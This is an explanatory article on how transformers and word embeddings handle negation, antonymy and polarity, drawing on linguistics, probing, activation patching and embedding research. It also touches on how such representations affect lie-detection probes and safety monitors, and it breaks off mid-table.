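# How Transformers Represent Negation, Antonymy and Polarity, and What It Means for AI Safety

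## What negation, antonymy and polarity are, and how a transformer could hold them

Negation is an operation that reverses or excludes whatever it applies to, and English usually marks it with "not", "no" or "never". Antonymy is the relation between words with opposite meanings, such as "hot" and "cold". Polarity is whether a statement is affirmative ("The door is locked") or negated ("The door is not locked"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015), every human language has negation and animal communication lacks it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn these contrasts while being trained to predict text. Nearly all of them are transformers, neural networks that turn text into vectors (lists of numbers) and use them to predict the next word.

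Much of AI safety depends on polarity. "Delete the backups" and "Do not delete the backups" differ only by "do not" but have opposite meanings. To refuse correctly, a model must distinguish a request to cause harm from a request to avoid it. A lie detector that uses a model's internal vectors will flag honest denials if it confuses "false" with "contains the word 'not'."

### Opposites with and without a middle

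In classical logic, negating a statement reverses its truth value. Negation in natural language is more complicated, first because of scope, the part of a sentence that a negation applies to. "You cannot go" denies permission to go, while "You can not go", with the stress on "not", gives permission to stay. Similarly, "She didn't marry him because he's poor" can mean either that his poverty kept her from marrying him or that she married him for some other reason.

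Opposed statements can be contradictories or contraries. Contradictories cannot both be true and cannot both be false, as with "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates isn't wise". Contraries cannot both be true but can both be false, as with "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates is unwise", since he may be somewhere in between. Most everyday antonyms form contraries. "Hot" and "cold" are gradable antonyms, words for opposite ends of a scale. Soup can be lukewarm, so "The soup is hot" and "The soup is cold" can both be false, and "not hot" does not mean "cold". "Alive" and "dead" have no such middle, so they work as contradictories for things that can be either, such as dogs, but not for stones, which are neither.

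A contrary is always a stronger claim than the contradictory. "Cold" implies "not hot", but something that is not hot need not be cold. A statement can also have several contraries but only one contradictory, however it is worded. The philosopher Peter Geach's example is "Every cat detests every dog". Both "No cat detests every dog" and "There is no dog that every cat detests" are contraries of it, but they are true under different conditions. A request for "the opposite" of a sentence may therefore have no single right answer. Two negatives also don't always cancel, because someone who is not unhappy need not be happy.

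Ordinary speech systematically blurs these distinctions. "I don't like him" literally denies liking but usually conveys dislike, and "I don't think it will rain" is understood as "I think it won't". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the inference to an unspoken premise that the speaker has an opinion either way, so when the speaker denies one option, the listener concludes the other. The inference is stronger for some words than for their opposites. People tend to take "not happy" to mean "rather unhappy", but they seldom take "not sad" to mean "happy". Anyone grading a language model has to allow for this. If a model continues "He is not happy, he is" with "miserable", the continuation doesn't follow logically, but plenty of human writers would have written the same thing.

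Many denials don't contain the word "not". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) lists prefixes and suffixes ("un-", "-less"), words of exclusion ("besides"), and verbs whose meaning is already negative, such as "refuse", "deny" and "avoid". In this taxonomy, "refuse" has negative polarity by itself, whereas "slow" does not and expresses opposition only when it appears with "fast".

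Contradiction in the loose sense is broader still. "The man is asleep" conflicts with "The man is running" but isn't its negation. The difference matters when building test data. *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval* (2025) used a language model to sort 275,000 sentence triplets, each with a contradicting sentence, and the model labelled only 79,595 of those contradictions as strict negations.

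### "Should not" and the denial of "should"

Someone who disagrees with "You should report it" may think "You should not report it" or only "You need not report it". Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, distinguishes these views by the position of the "not". The definitions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), with everyday verbs added.

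| Status of an action | Definition | Everyday verb |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | Doing it is obligatory | must |
| Impermissible | Not doing it is obligatory | can't, must not |
| Omissible | Doing it is not obligatory | needn't |
| Permissible | Not doing it is not obligatory | may |
| Optional | Neither doing it nor not doing it is obligatory | may, but needn't |

If obligations never conflict, every action is exactly one of obligatory, optional or impermissible. If "should" expresses obligation, then "should" and "should not" are contraries, and both are false of any optional action. Elkins and Chun (2026) use this distinction to score moral judgements in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*. They count a model's disagreement with "They should not do it" as declining to forbid the action, not as endorsing it.

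People have long tended to hear "not obliged to" as "obliged not to". The medieval theologian Anselm of Canterbury noticed this in Latin, where it was hard to say that a man was not obliged to marry without seeming to order him to stay celibate. An AI system that read "You need not ask for approval" as "You must not ask for approval" would make a serious mistake, because it would treat the removal of a duty as a new duty not to ask.

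### Polarity and valence

Researchers who study opinion and emotion in text also use "polarity" to mean whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. "Valence" is the clearer name for that property, which varies independently of negation. "The patient recovered" and "The patient died" are both affirmative, but only the first is good news. Adding "did not" reverses the valence of each, so "The patient did not die" is a negated sentence with good valence.

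A researcher who compares only "The patient recovered" with "The patient did not recover" changes polarity and valence together, and so cannot tell which of them a difference inside the model reflects. Adding the two sentences about dying separates polarity from valence, because in that pair the negated sentence describes the better outcome.

Polarity is sometimes hard to assign. The logician Gottlob Frege listed "Christ is immortal", "Christ lives forever", "Christ is mortal" and their negations, and asked which of these thoughts were affirmative. Experimenters mostly avoid this problem by using polarity pairs, two inputs that differ only in whether the statement is negated.

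### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, often several thousand numbers long. Every layer then adds its output to the vector at each token, and this running sum is called the residual stream. The vector at one token and one layer is called an activation.

Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention consists of heads that move information between tokens. At each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of their transformed vectors to the stream at the current position. The MLP works on each token separately. It consists of many neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and, when active, adds its own vector to the stream. Because heads use only the current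 and earlier tokens, in "An animal that cannot fly is a" the activations at "fly" can include information from "cannot", but those at "animal" can't.

At the last token the model converts the final vector into one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Only differences between logits matter. A lead of 3 for one word over another makes it about 20 times as likely, since e³ is roughly 20. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, write the final vector as a plain sum:

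final vector = token embedding + the attention and MLP outputs of every layer

The embedding is the vector the model looked up at the start. Everything after this sum is linear except for a rescaling step just before the logits, so a researcher can work out how much each component contributed to the score for "bird".

### Why "not" does not add up

For many prompts, adding up the evidence from each word is enough to find the answer. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, "The Colosseum is in the country of", the word "Colosseum" favours Italian things, "country" favours names of countries, and together they give "Italy". Adding up evidence is not enough for "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The word "not" can attach to any concept, so by itself it favours no particular answer, and "amphibian" favours "frog", which the sentence excludes.

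No choice of fixed weights for each word can capture the effect of "not". Suppose each word adds a constant amount to the lead of "frog" over "dog". The lead should be positive after "an animal that is an amphibian" and negative after "an animal that is a mammal". Inserting "not" should reverse the sign in both cases, so "not" would have to contribute a negative number in the first and a positive number in the second. No constant can do both, so the contribution of "not" has to depend on the phrase in its scope.

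A transformer can do this. An attention head can move information about "not" to the position of "amphibian", and the MLP there, being nonlinear, can respond to the two words together in a way that it doesn't respond to either alone. The last step is still a sum, but its terms already reflect the combination of the two words.

Handling negation also takes more than excluding an answer. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that "What is not the capital of Spain?" calls for a city other than Madrid, so the model has to drop the answer but keep its category. The remaining options depend on the kind of opposition. "Not dead" leaves one obvious word, "alive", while "not hot" leaves part of the temperature scale and "not an amphibian" leaves most of the animal kingdom.

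### Tools for looking inside

The simplest tool is the linear probe, a classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of activations. To train one, a researcher collects activations for many labelled inputs, for example half negated and half not, and fits one weight to each number in the activation vector. The weights define a direction in activation space along which the property varies. The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards. If a truth probe scores 0 on negated statements, the activations still separate the true ones from the false ones, but the probe's direction has the wrong sign for them. A high score can also mislead, because a probe will use anything that separates the two groups, including sentence length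 or the presence of "not".

Cosine similarity compares two vectors by the angle between them. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and -1 the opposite direction. A model can still distinguish two vectors with a high cosine similarity, though people often assume it can't. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, -1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but a probe that uses only the second number can always tell them apart. If the first number represents the topic and the second the polarity, a statement and its denial can point in almost the same direction and still be perfectly distinguishable.

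The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, converts an intermediate activation to logits as if the model ended there, giving a list of words that the activation promotes. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), the method works near the output but often fails in earlier layers, whose vectors are not yet in the format that the output step expects. The newer Jacobian lens corrects for this using the average effect that an activation at a given layer has on later outputs. With either lens, a word read from an activation may play no part in producing the answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats its Jacobian lens readouts as descriptions, not as evidence of what the model causally uses.

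Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. A researcher runs the model on "An animal that can fly is a" and stores its activations, then runs it on the version with "cannot" and overwrites a single activation with the stored one. If the lead of "bird" goes back up, that activation was carrying part of the effect of the negation. Ablation is a blunter variant that sets a component's output to zero or to its average. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such interventions the gold standard for locating a behaviour. They are slow, because each component needs its own run. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) lists choices that affect the results, including which prompts to pair, how large a piece to patch and how to measure the change. Inserting "not" also moves every later token along by one, so the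 researcher has to match up the positions before swapping activations.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because a model stores more features than it has neurons, packing them in as nearly perpendicular directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network used to unpack them. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features, and its training penalises reconstruction errors and heavy use of features. Zhang and colleagues put the usual number of features at 16 to 128 times the length of the activation. They also warn that broad, frequent features can crowd out specific ones and that small reconstruction errors can build up. A feature's label also doesn't guarantee polarity, since a feature that researchers have named "amphibian" may be just as active in "not an amphibian".

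### Encoded, read out, acted on

Zhou and colleagues observed that some models complete the earlier prompt "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". We can't tell from the wrong answer alone what went wrong.

A failure involving negation could have one of three causes. The model may not encode the contrast at all, so that its activations do not differ systematically between "can fly" and "cannot fly" and no later step can detect the difference. The model may encode the contrast, but a later layer or an outside monitor misreads it, as when a probe classifies "cannot fly" as "fly". Or the model may encode the contrast and read it correctly, but its behaviour does not reflect it because other evidence outweighs it.

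In a hypothetical example of the last case, a model favors "bird" over "dog" by 5 logits after "can fly" and by 1 after "cannot fly". The negation shifts the lead by 4 logits in the right direction, but the model still answers "bird". Zhou and colleagues measure the shift and the answer separately. Sensitivity is the share of polarity pairs in which adding the negation shifts the lead in the right direction. Accuracy on negated prompts is the share in which the right answer comes out ahead. A model could in principle score 100% on sensitivity and 0% on accuracy on negated prompts.

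A correct answer can also mislead. A model that answers "dog" to every prompt completes "An animal that cannot fly is a" correctly without understanding "cannot", and only the affirmative version, "An animal that can fly is a", exposes the failure. The remedies also differ. If the model doesn't represent the contrast, the model needs to change. If it represents the contrast but something else outweighs it, that other influence needs to be weakened. If a monitor misreads the contrast, a better probe may be enough.

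## Antonyms: similar vectors, separable meanings

A language model can tell "hot" from "cold" only if its vectors for the two words differ in some usable way. Because of how models learn words, the vectors of opposites are about as similar as the vectors of synonyms. For years, this similarity led many researchers to assume that word vectors barely recorded the difference between opposites.

### Why opposites get similar vectors

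Most methods for learning word vectors rely on the distributional hypothesis, which goes back to the linguists Zellig Harris and John Firth in the 1950s and holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. These methods learn about a word only from the words around it. The words around "hot" and "cold" are mostly the same, because people use both to describe the same things. "The water is hot" and "the water is cold" differ only in their last word, so they count as evidence that "hot" and "cold" are alike.

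Suppose a program counts how often each word on the left appears near each word along the top. The numbers are invented.

| | water | weather | drink | burn | ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 80 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| cold | 70 | 70 | 40 | 2 | 25 |
| scorching | 2 | 40 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Each row is a crude word vector. The cosine similarity of two rows is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the rows' lengths. For "hot" and "cold" this is 11,965 / (113.7 × 109.7), or 0.96. For "hot" and "scorching" it is only 0.58, because people rarely talk about scorching water or scorching drinks. By this measure, the antonym is a better match for "hot" than the near-synonym is. The rows still contain the contrast between "hot" and "cold", whose similarity drops to 0.32 on the "burn" and "ice" columns alone. In the full rows, the much larger counts for water,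 weather and drink outweigh those two columns.

Practical methods don't use raw counts. Many of them instead approximate pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word w and a context word c occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ]

If "hot" and "water" occur together ten times as often as chance predicts, their PMI is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. Naito, Yokoi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Additive Compositionality*, show that two of the most widely used methods, word2vec and GloVe, roughly satisfy a simple equation once one subtracts the average vector:

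v_w · u_c ≈ PMI(w, c)

Here v_w is the vector of the word w, and u_c is a separate vector for c as a context word. If "hot" and "cold" have nearly the same PMI with some context word, then v_hot − v_cold has a dot product of about zero with that word's context vector. When this holds for almost every context word, the difference has to be small, so the two antonyms have similar vectors. The difference can't be zero, however, because it also has to reproduce the unequal PMIs with "burn" and "ice".

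Trained vectors behave as the equation predicts. Naito and colleagues report a cosine similarity of about 0.5 between "hate" and "love" in word2vec, whereas random directions would give values near 0. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) reports that in GloVe vectors, the nearest neighbour of "east" is "west", and the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

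### Pushing antonyms apart

Mrkšić and colleagues worked on dialogue systems that help people find restaurants. Such a system can build its own dictionary by treating every word close to "expensive" as a synonym. If "cheaper" is among those words, the system sends people to the wrong restaurants. Problems like this led researchers to add information about opposites from outside the text.

One approach adds information about synonyms and antonyms during training. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu, 2016) uses the fact that some context words distinguish antonyms better than others. In its example, "conception" occurs with "formal" and its synonyms but not with "informal", "rumor" occurs only on the "informal" side, and "issue" occurs with both, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The method adds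 a term to the training objective that rewards similarity between a word and its synonyms and penalises similarity between a word and its antonyms, separately for each context word.

They trained with 363,309 synonym pairs and 38,423 antonym pairs from WordNet, a hand-built database of word meanings, and the online dictionary Wordnik. When they used cosine similarity to tell antonym pairs from synonym pairs, the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.90 for adjectives and from 0.65 to 0.81 for verbs, but only from 0.66 to 0.72 for nouns. They don't describe removing the test pairs from the training lists, so part of the gain may come from pairs that the training had already pushed apart.

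Mrkšić and colleagues left the training alone and repaired finished vectors, a procedure they called counter-fitting. With d standing for 1 minus the cosine similarity of two words, the procedure moves the vectors so as to reduce this cost:

cost = sum over antonym pairs of max(0, 1 − d) + sum over synonym pairs of d + sum over neighbouring words of max(0, new d − old d)

The antonym term pushes opposites apart, the synonym term pulls synonyms together, and the last term keeps words close to their original neighbours to preserve the other information in the vectors. The antonym term falls to zero once d reaches 1, when the two vectors are at a right angle, so counter-fitting makes "hot" and "cold" look unrelated rather than opposite.

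The procedure took less than two minutes on a laptop, but it needed 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs from WordNet and a database of paraphrases. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". On SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs that people have rated for similarity, the rank correlation between GloVe's similarities and the human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58. WordNet's antonyms alone raised it to 0.52, while the paraphrase database's synonyms alone raised it only to 0.46, so the lack of information about antonyms accounted for much of the original error. Of eight badly misjudged word pairs that counter-fitting corrected, five were not among the listed synonyms and antonyms.

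For the restaurant system, Mrkšić and colleagues also treated all competing answers to the same question as antonyms, which pushed the vectors for "Chinese" and "Indian" apart. Dictionaries don't list these words as opposites, but a diner who asks for one doesn't want the other. The score for tracking what users wanted rose modestly, from 72.5 to 73.4 for GloVe vectors. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) introduced a successor called Attract-Repel. Counter-fitting moves a pair together or apart without regard to other words, while Attract-Repel also takes account of how the pair relates to them.

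Samenko, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2020) argue in *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* that word vectors already contain the contrast that all of these repairs treat as missing. They trained a small neural network, the contrasting map, that takes an ordinary word vector and outputs a shorter one, with synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. They trained it on 65,292 labelled pairs, and none of the words in those pairs appeared in the test set. A standard classifier correctly labelled 67% of test pairs as synonyms or antonyms using the original word2vec vectors and 85% using the mapped ones. For FastText, another set of word vectors, the figures were 73% and 88%.

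The map's only input is the original vector, so any distinction it makes between unseen words must already be in that vector. Training on the labels teaches the map which information in the vector to use. The paper doesn't give the proportion of synonyms to antonyms, so it's unclear how far 67% is above guessing. Some of the accuracy may also come from spelling, because FastText builds its vectors partly from pieces of words, and a prefix such as "un-" can help identify an antonym.

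### Subtracting what opposites share

Naito and colleagues offer a more precise account of where the contrast sits. They begin with the fact that a word has no opposite in isolation. The opposite of "mother" is "father" among parents, but "daughter" in the relationship between parent and child. So they define an antonym relative to a category, which is simply a set of words, and measure each word from the category's average vector instead of from zero. They call the result a conditional embedding:

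conditional embedding of w = v_w − v_A

where v_A is the average of all the words in category A, weighted by how common they are. They then treat "not w" as everything in the category except w. If w accounts for a share p of the category's uses, then

v_A = p v_w + (1 − p) v_rest

and rearranging gives

v_rest − v_A = −[p / (1 − p)] (v_w − v_A)

The minus sign means that the two opposites point in exactly reverse directions once their shared category is subtracted. As a toy example, let "hot" and "cold" be the earlier vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine similarity is −1.

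The formula is weaker than it seems, for two reasons. In a category of two equally common words, it holds for any vectors, even those of "hot" and "guitar", because any two points lie on opposite sides of their midpoint. In larger categories, it describes a word's contradictory ("not hot") rather than its antonym ("cold"). If "hot" is one of ten equally common temperature words, p / (1 − p) is 1/9, so the formula places "not hot" on the opposite side of the category's centre from "hot", but only a ninth as far from it. That position suits "not hot", which can include "warm" and "cool", but "cold" should be much further from the centre.

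The evidence for the formula is also thin. Naito and colleagues plotted the GloVe vectors of the numbers from −9 to 9, excluding 0. Among the positive numbers alone, 1 and 9 fell on opposite sides of the centre. When the negative numbers were included, 1 and 9 fell on the same side, opposite the negatives. This supports the idea that opposition depends on the category, but the plot covers only numbers and the researchers judged it by eye. Anyone using the method also has to choose the category, and that choice largely determines which words count as opposites.

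### Probing transformers for antonymy

Word2vec and GloVe give each word a single fixed vector, whereas a transformer updates its vectors at every layer. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) tests whether these updates separate opposites, and compares how well cosine similarity and linear probes detect the separation.

They used three models: Pythia-70M with 6 layers, GPT-2 with 12 and Llama 3.1 8B with 32. From WordNet they drew 1,000 pairs each of synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms (more general words, such as "animal" for "dog") and hyponyms (more specific words, such as "beagle" for "dog"). They added 1,000 random pairs of unrelated words. They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "Consider A and B together", which made 15,000 inputs. At every layer they averaged the activations over all the tokens and trained a probe to sort the inputs into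 the five classes. No word in the test set had appeared in training, so the probe could not rely on memorised words.

The cosine test used the words without the sentences. In Pythia, the cosine similarities of synonyms and antonyms differed modestly at the embedding layer, and the difference vanished in later layers. In GPT-2 and Llama, the similarities also became nearly the same for all relations, though a slight separation returned at Llama's final layer. Cosine similarity therefore stopped distinguishing relations between words in general, not just antonyms. The probes gave very different results. The table shows their accuracy at each model's best layer, where guessing would score 0.20.

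| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Hyponym | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Hypernym | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Synonym | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

In every model, antonymy was the easiest of the four relations to decode and synonymy the hardest, even though antonymy was expected to be a problem for word vectors. But the 0.98 figure needs careful interpretation.

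The probe scored 0.93 on random pairs, even though random words have no relation for a model to encode. It may recognise these pairs by the absence of any connection, or by some incidental property of the words, so high accuracy on a class doesn't prove that the model represents the relation the class is named after. Each score is also the share of one class that the probe labelled correctly, so it doesn't show how many pairs from other classes the probe wrongly labelled as antonyms. The probe mislabelled 26% of Llama's synonyms, and if it labelled most of those as antonyms, it separates the two relations less well than 0.98 suggests.

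Spelling could also help the probe identify antonyms, because many English antonyms share a stem, as "happy" and "unhappy" do. Keeping the training words out of the test set doesn't remove this cue. A probe that has learned to detect a stem repeated with "un-" will recognise "kind" and "unkind" as antonyms without having been trained on either word. Diera and Scherp describe no control for this. A simple one would be to test only antonyms with different stems, such as "hot" and "cold", and to add non-antonyms that share a stem, such as "happy" and "happiness".

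The probe and cosine results aren't fully comparable either. The cosine test compared the vectors of separate words, whereas the probe read a single vector from a sentence that contained both. A model could give "hot" and "cold" similar vectors as separate words and still compute that they are opposites when they appear together. The probe's success is evidence of that computation, but weaker evidence about the words' own vectors. The wording of the sentence also affected the probe's accuracy. When Diera and Scherp switched to the new template "A occurs with B", Llama's accuracy, averaged over relations and layers, fell from 0.72 to 0.47, although accuracy at the best layer held up.

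Diera and Scherp then intervened on the activations. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the 256 features with the most weight in Llama's probe for each relation. Inserting the antonym features into random pairs raised the share that the probe classified as antonyms by 79 percentage points, and deleting them from real antonym pairs changed the probe's classification in 62% of cases. Inserting or deleting randomly chosen features had less than a tenth of the effect. These results don't show that the model itself uses the antonym features, because the experiment measured only the probe's classifications, and the features were chosen for their influence on those classifications. Diera and Scherp don't claim any effect on the words that the model predicts. Testing whether a model uses its knowledge of opposites would require asking it for an opposite and intervening on how it produces the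 answer.

### How a model produces an antonym

If a model reads word pairs such as "big, small" and "fast, slow", followed by "hot", it will usually continue with "cold", even though the prompt doesn't name the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the part of the model that carries the instruction "give the opposite". They mainly tested GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 448 attention heads.

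They first recorded each head's average output at the last token of prompts with ten correct examples. Then they shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer followed any rule. In these shuffled prompts, they replaced one head's output at a time with its stored average to see which heads restored the right answer. They repeated this for 18 tasks and kept the ten heads with the largest average effect. A task's function vector is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs for that task.

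Adding the antonym vector at layer 9 made GPT-J produce antonyms in ordinary sentences that don't ask for any. After 'The word "x", means', where x is the test word, the share of completions that included the antonym rose from 1.5% to 55.2%. It rose from 2.4% to 52.7% even when the prompt asked for a synonym, with "The word x can be understood as a synonym for". Todd and colleagues scored only words whose antonyms GPT-J can give when it has ten examples, so these figures measure how often the vector triggers an ability the model already has.

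A single function vector yields "cold" from "hot" and "hot" from "cold", so it must trigger a later computation whose result depends on the word. Adding a fixed vector a to each word couldn't produce both results, because hot + a = cold and cold + a = hot together give 2a = 0, which means a does nothing. The same problem rules out a fixed contribution for "not".

Two further results fit this explanation. Adding the vector at the last layers, where little computation remains, has almost no effect. And when Todd and colleagues converted the vector directly to words, the top five were "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which suggest reversal in general, not specific antonyms. With a substitute vector that promoted the same top 100 words by the same amounts, the model gave the correct antonym only 4.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the original.

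*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) repeated the antonym task in GPT-J and Gemma-2-2B, but selected the heads whose outputs on the task deviate most from a predicted average. This avoids the long search by patching. The deviations also work as function vectors, and seven to ten of the ten selected heads stayed the same across different sets of prompts.

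The later computation could be multiplication by a fixed matrix, which can swap two words, whereas adding a fixed vector can't. In the toy example, a matrix that reverses the sign of the second number turns (10, 1) into (10, −1) and back again. Every attention head applies a fixed matrix to the vectors it moves.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, searched those matrices for antonyms without running the models. For each head, they calculated which words it would promote if it attended to a given word. They counted a head as an antonym head if the right antonym was among its top 10 words (top 25 for Llama, whose vocabulary is larger) for at least 15% of known pairs. All six models they examined had such heads, from 5 in Llama 3.1 8B to 15 in Phi-2 and Pythia 12B. The best head in Llama 3.1 70B succeeded on 62% of the pairs. Synonym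 heads were rarer, between 1 and 7 per model. Most of the models also had a few heads that lowered the antonym's score.

These scores describe what a head could do. Elhelo and Geva checked them against what the heads actually promoted on short prompts and found correlations of 0.86 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.91 in Llama 3.1 70B. They also tested whether models depend on the heads for 13 relations by switching off the relevant ones. In Pythia 12B, this cut accuracy on capital cities from 97% to zero. Antonymy wasn't among the 13 relations, so they didn't establish that the models depend on the antonym heads.

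In 2025 Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers broke the model's activations down into sparse features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and traced which features influenced which. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages. Together they activated features for largeness, while separate features represented the language and turned "large" into the right word for it.

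The researchers tested this account by replacing one part at a time. When they swapped the oppositeness features for synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in each language. When they swapped the smallness features for features of "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot". So the model represents the operation separately from the word it applies to, and both of them largely separately from the language. Unlike Diera and Scherp's interventions, these swaps changed the model's output. For the synonym swap to work, though, the synonym features had to be six times as strong as in a normal synonym prompt, which suggests that the features capture only part of the mechanism. The features for "synonym" and "antonym" also don't point in opposite directions, even though they have opposite effects.

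The oppositeness features seem to act by changing which words attention heads attend to, but Anthropic's method couldn't trace influence through attention, which leaves a gap in the explanation. Elhelo and Geva's antonym heads would fill it. The request for an opposite would direct an antonym head to "small", and the head's matrix would turn it into "large". Nobody has yet shown both steps in the same model.

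### What antonym collapse means

Antonym collapse is mainly a problem with using cosine similarity as the measure. "Hot" and "cold" have a high cosine similarity because they appear in similar contexts, and that score doesn't reliably predict whether a model will confuse them. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gave the opposite of "small".

The similarity between antonyms' vectors does harm when a system relies on similarity alone. The restaurant system failed because it treated neighbouring words as interchangeable, and a safety monitor that flagged activations for their closeness to known bad examples would run the same risk. Such a system needs a component that has learned which differences matter, such as a linear probe. Like counter-fitting in 2016, a probe needs labelled examples of opposites to learn this. Its reliability also depends on those examples, because a probe that has learned opposites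 partly from the prefix "un-" may fail on "hot" and "cold".

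## Sentence embeddings: why a sentence and its denial look alike

Search tools usually compare whole sentences or passages, not single words. Many use an embedding model, a transformer that turns a text into one vector, and treat two texts as close in meaning if their vectors have a high cosine similarity. A sentence and its denial often score very high, partly because standard training does little to push their vectors apart.

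### From a sentence to one vector

An embedding model computes an activation for every token and then reduces them to one vector, either by averaging them or by keeping only the activation at a special token that stands for the whole text. In a 20-word sentence, "not" is one of 20 terms in the average, and the other 19 words also appear in the affirmative version. Attention can prevent this dilution by carrying information about "not" to the other words before the averaging, but whether a model learns to do that depends on its training.

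Embedding models learn by contrast. Each training example has an anchor text q, a matching text p⁺ such as a paraphrase, and several non-matching texts p⁻. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, use a standard loss, which for one anchor is

loss = −log [ e^sim(q, p⁺) / (e^sim(q, p⁺) + sum over p⁻ of e^sim(q, p⁻)) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity. The loss falls as the match moves closer to the anchor and the other texts move away. Usually the non-matching texts are random, so an anchor about polar bears competes with texts about football and tax. The model can reject those by topic alone, and nothing in the loss pushes "Polar bears hibernate" away from "Polar bears do not hibernate".

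The remedy is to train with hard negatives, texts that share most of a sentence's words but contradict it. Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write negated versions of 31,000 sentences as hard negatives, and softened versions (using phrases like "will probably") as matches. Before this training, the encoder MPNet placed "Global warming is real" slightly closer to "Global warming is a hoax" (similarity 0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). Afterwards, its similarity to the "hoax" sentence was 0.39 and its similarity to the "no doubt" sentence was 0.85.

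The untrained scores are so high because adding a short component at right angles to a sentence's vector changes its direction only slightly. If the sentence's vector has length 1 and negation adds a perpendicular component 31% as long, the denial's vector has length √(1 + 0.31²) = 1.047. The cosine between sentence and denial is then 1 / 1.047, or 0.955.

This is an idealisation. The 31% comes from *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which measured the length of the difference between an encoder's vectors for "not X" and "X" but didn't show that the difference lies at right angles to "X". Assuming a right angle matters little, because if both vectors have length 1, a difference of length 0.31 means a cosine of 1 − 0.31²/2, or 0.952, whatever its direction.

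A rewording that barely changes a sentence's meaning can even move its vector further than a negation does. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using the SONAR encoder and a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

### A negated copy against a true paraphrase

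*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested how common such reversals are. It compared eight universal embedding models, which are meant to serve many tasks without further training, with two older sentence encoders. The eight came from the GTE, BGE, E5 and mxbai families. The sentences came from a benchmark of pairs that people had rated for similarity, and a rule-based tool produced a negated copy of the first sentence in each pair.

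People rated one pair, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. The model gte-base-en-v1.5 scored this pair 0.82, but scored the first sentence and its negated copy 0.94. Across the universal models, the negated copy was closer to the original than the paraphrase was in about 23% of the pairs that people had rated 0.8 or higher, and in 52% of those rated between 0.6 and 0.8.

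Cao then tried to recover the contrast without retraining the encoders. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension of the vector, so we can calculate how much more each dimension adds to the paraphrase's similarity than to the negated copy's. Cao's adapter averages this difference over the training examples to get v_k for dimension k, then gives the dimension a weight proportional to e^(a·v_k), where a sets the strength of the correction. In the earlier toy example of (10, 1) and (10, −1), multiplying the second number by 10 would lower the cosine from 0.98 to 0.

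The table shows accuracy before and after reweighting. SemAntoNeg is a harder test in which a model must pick the one true paraphrase from three candidates that combine negations with antonyms.

| Test | Chance | Original | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase or negated copy, 8 universal models | 50% | 77.3% | 81.9% |
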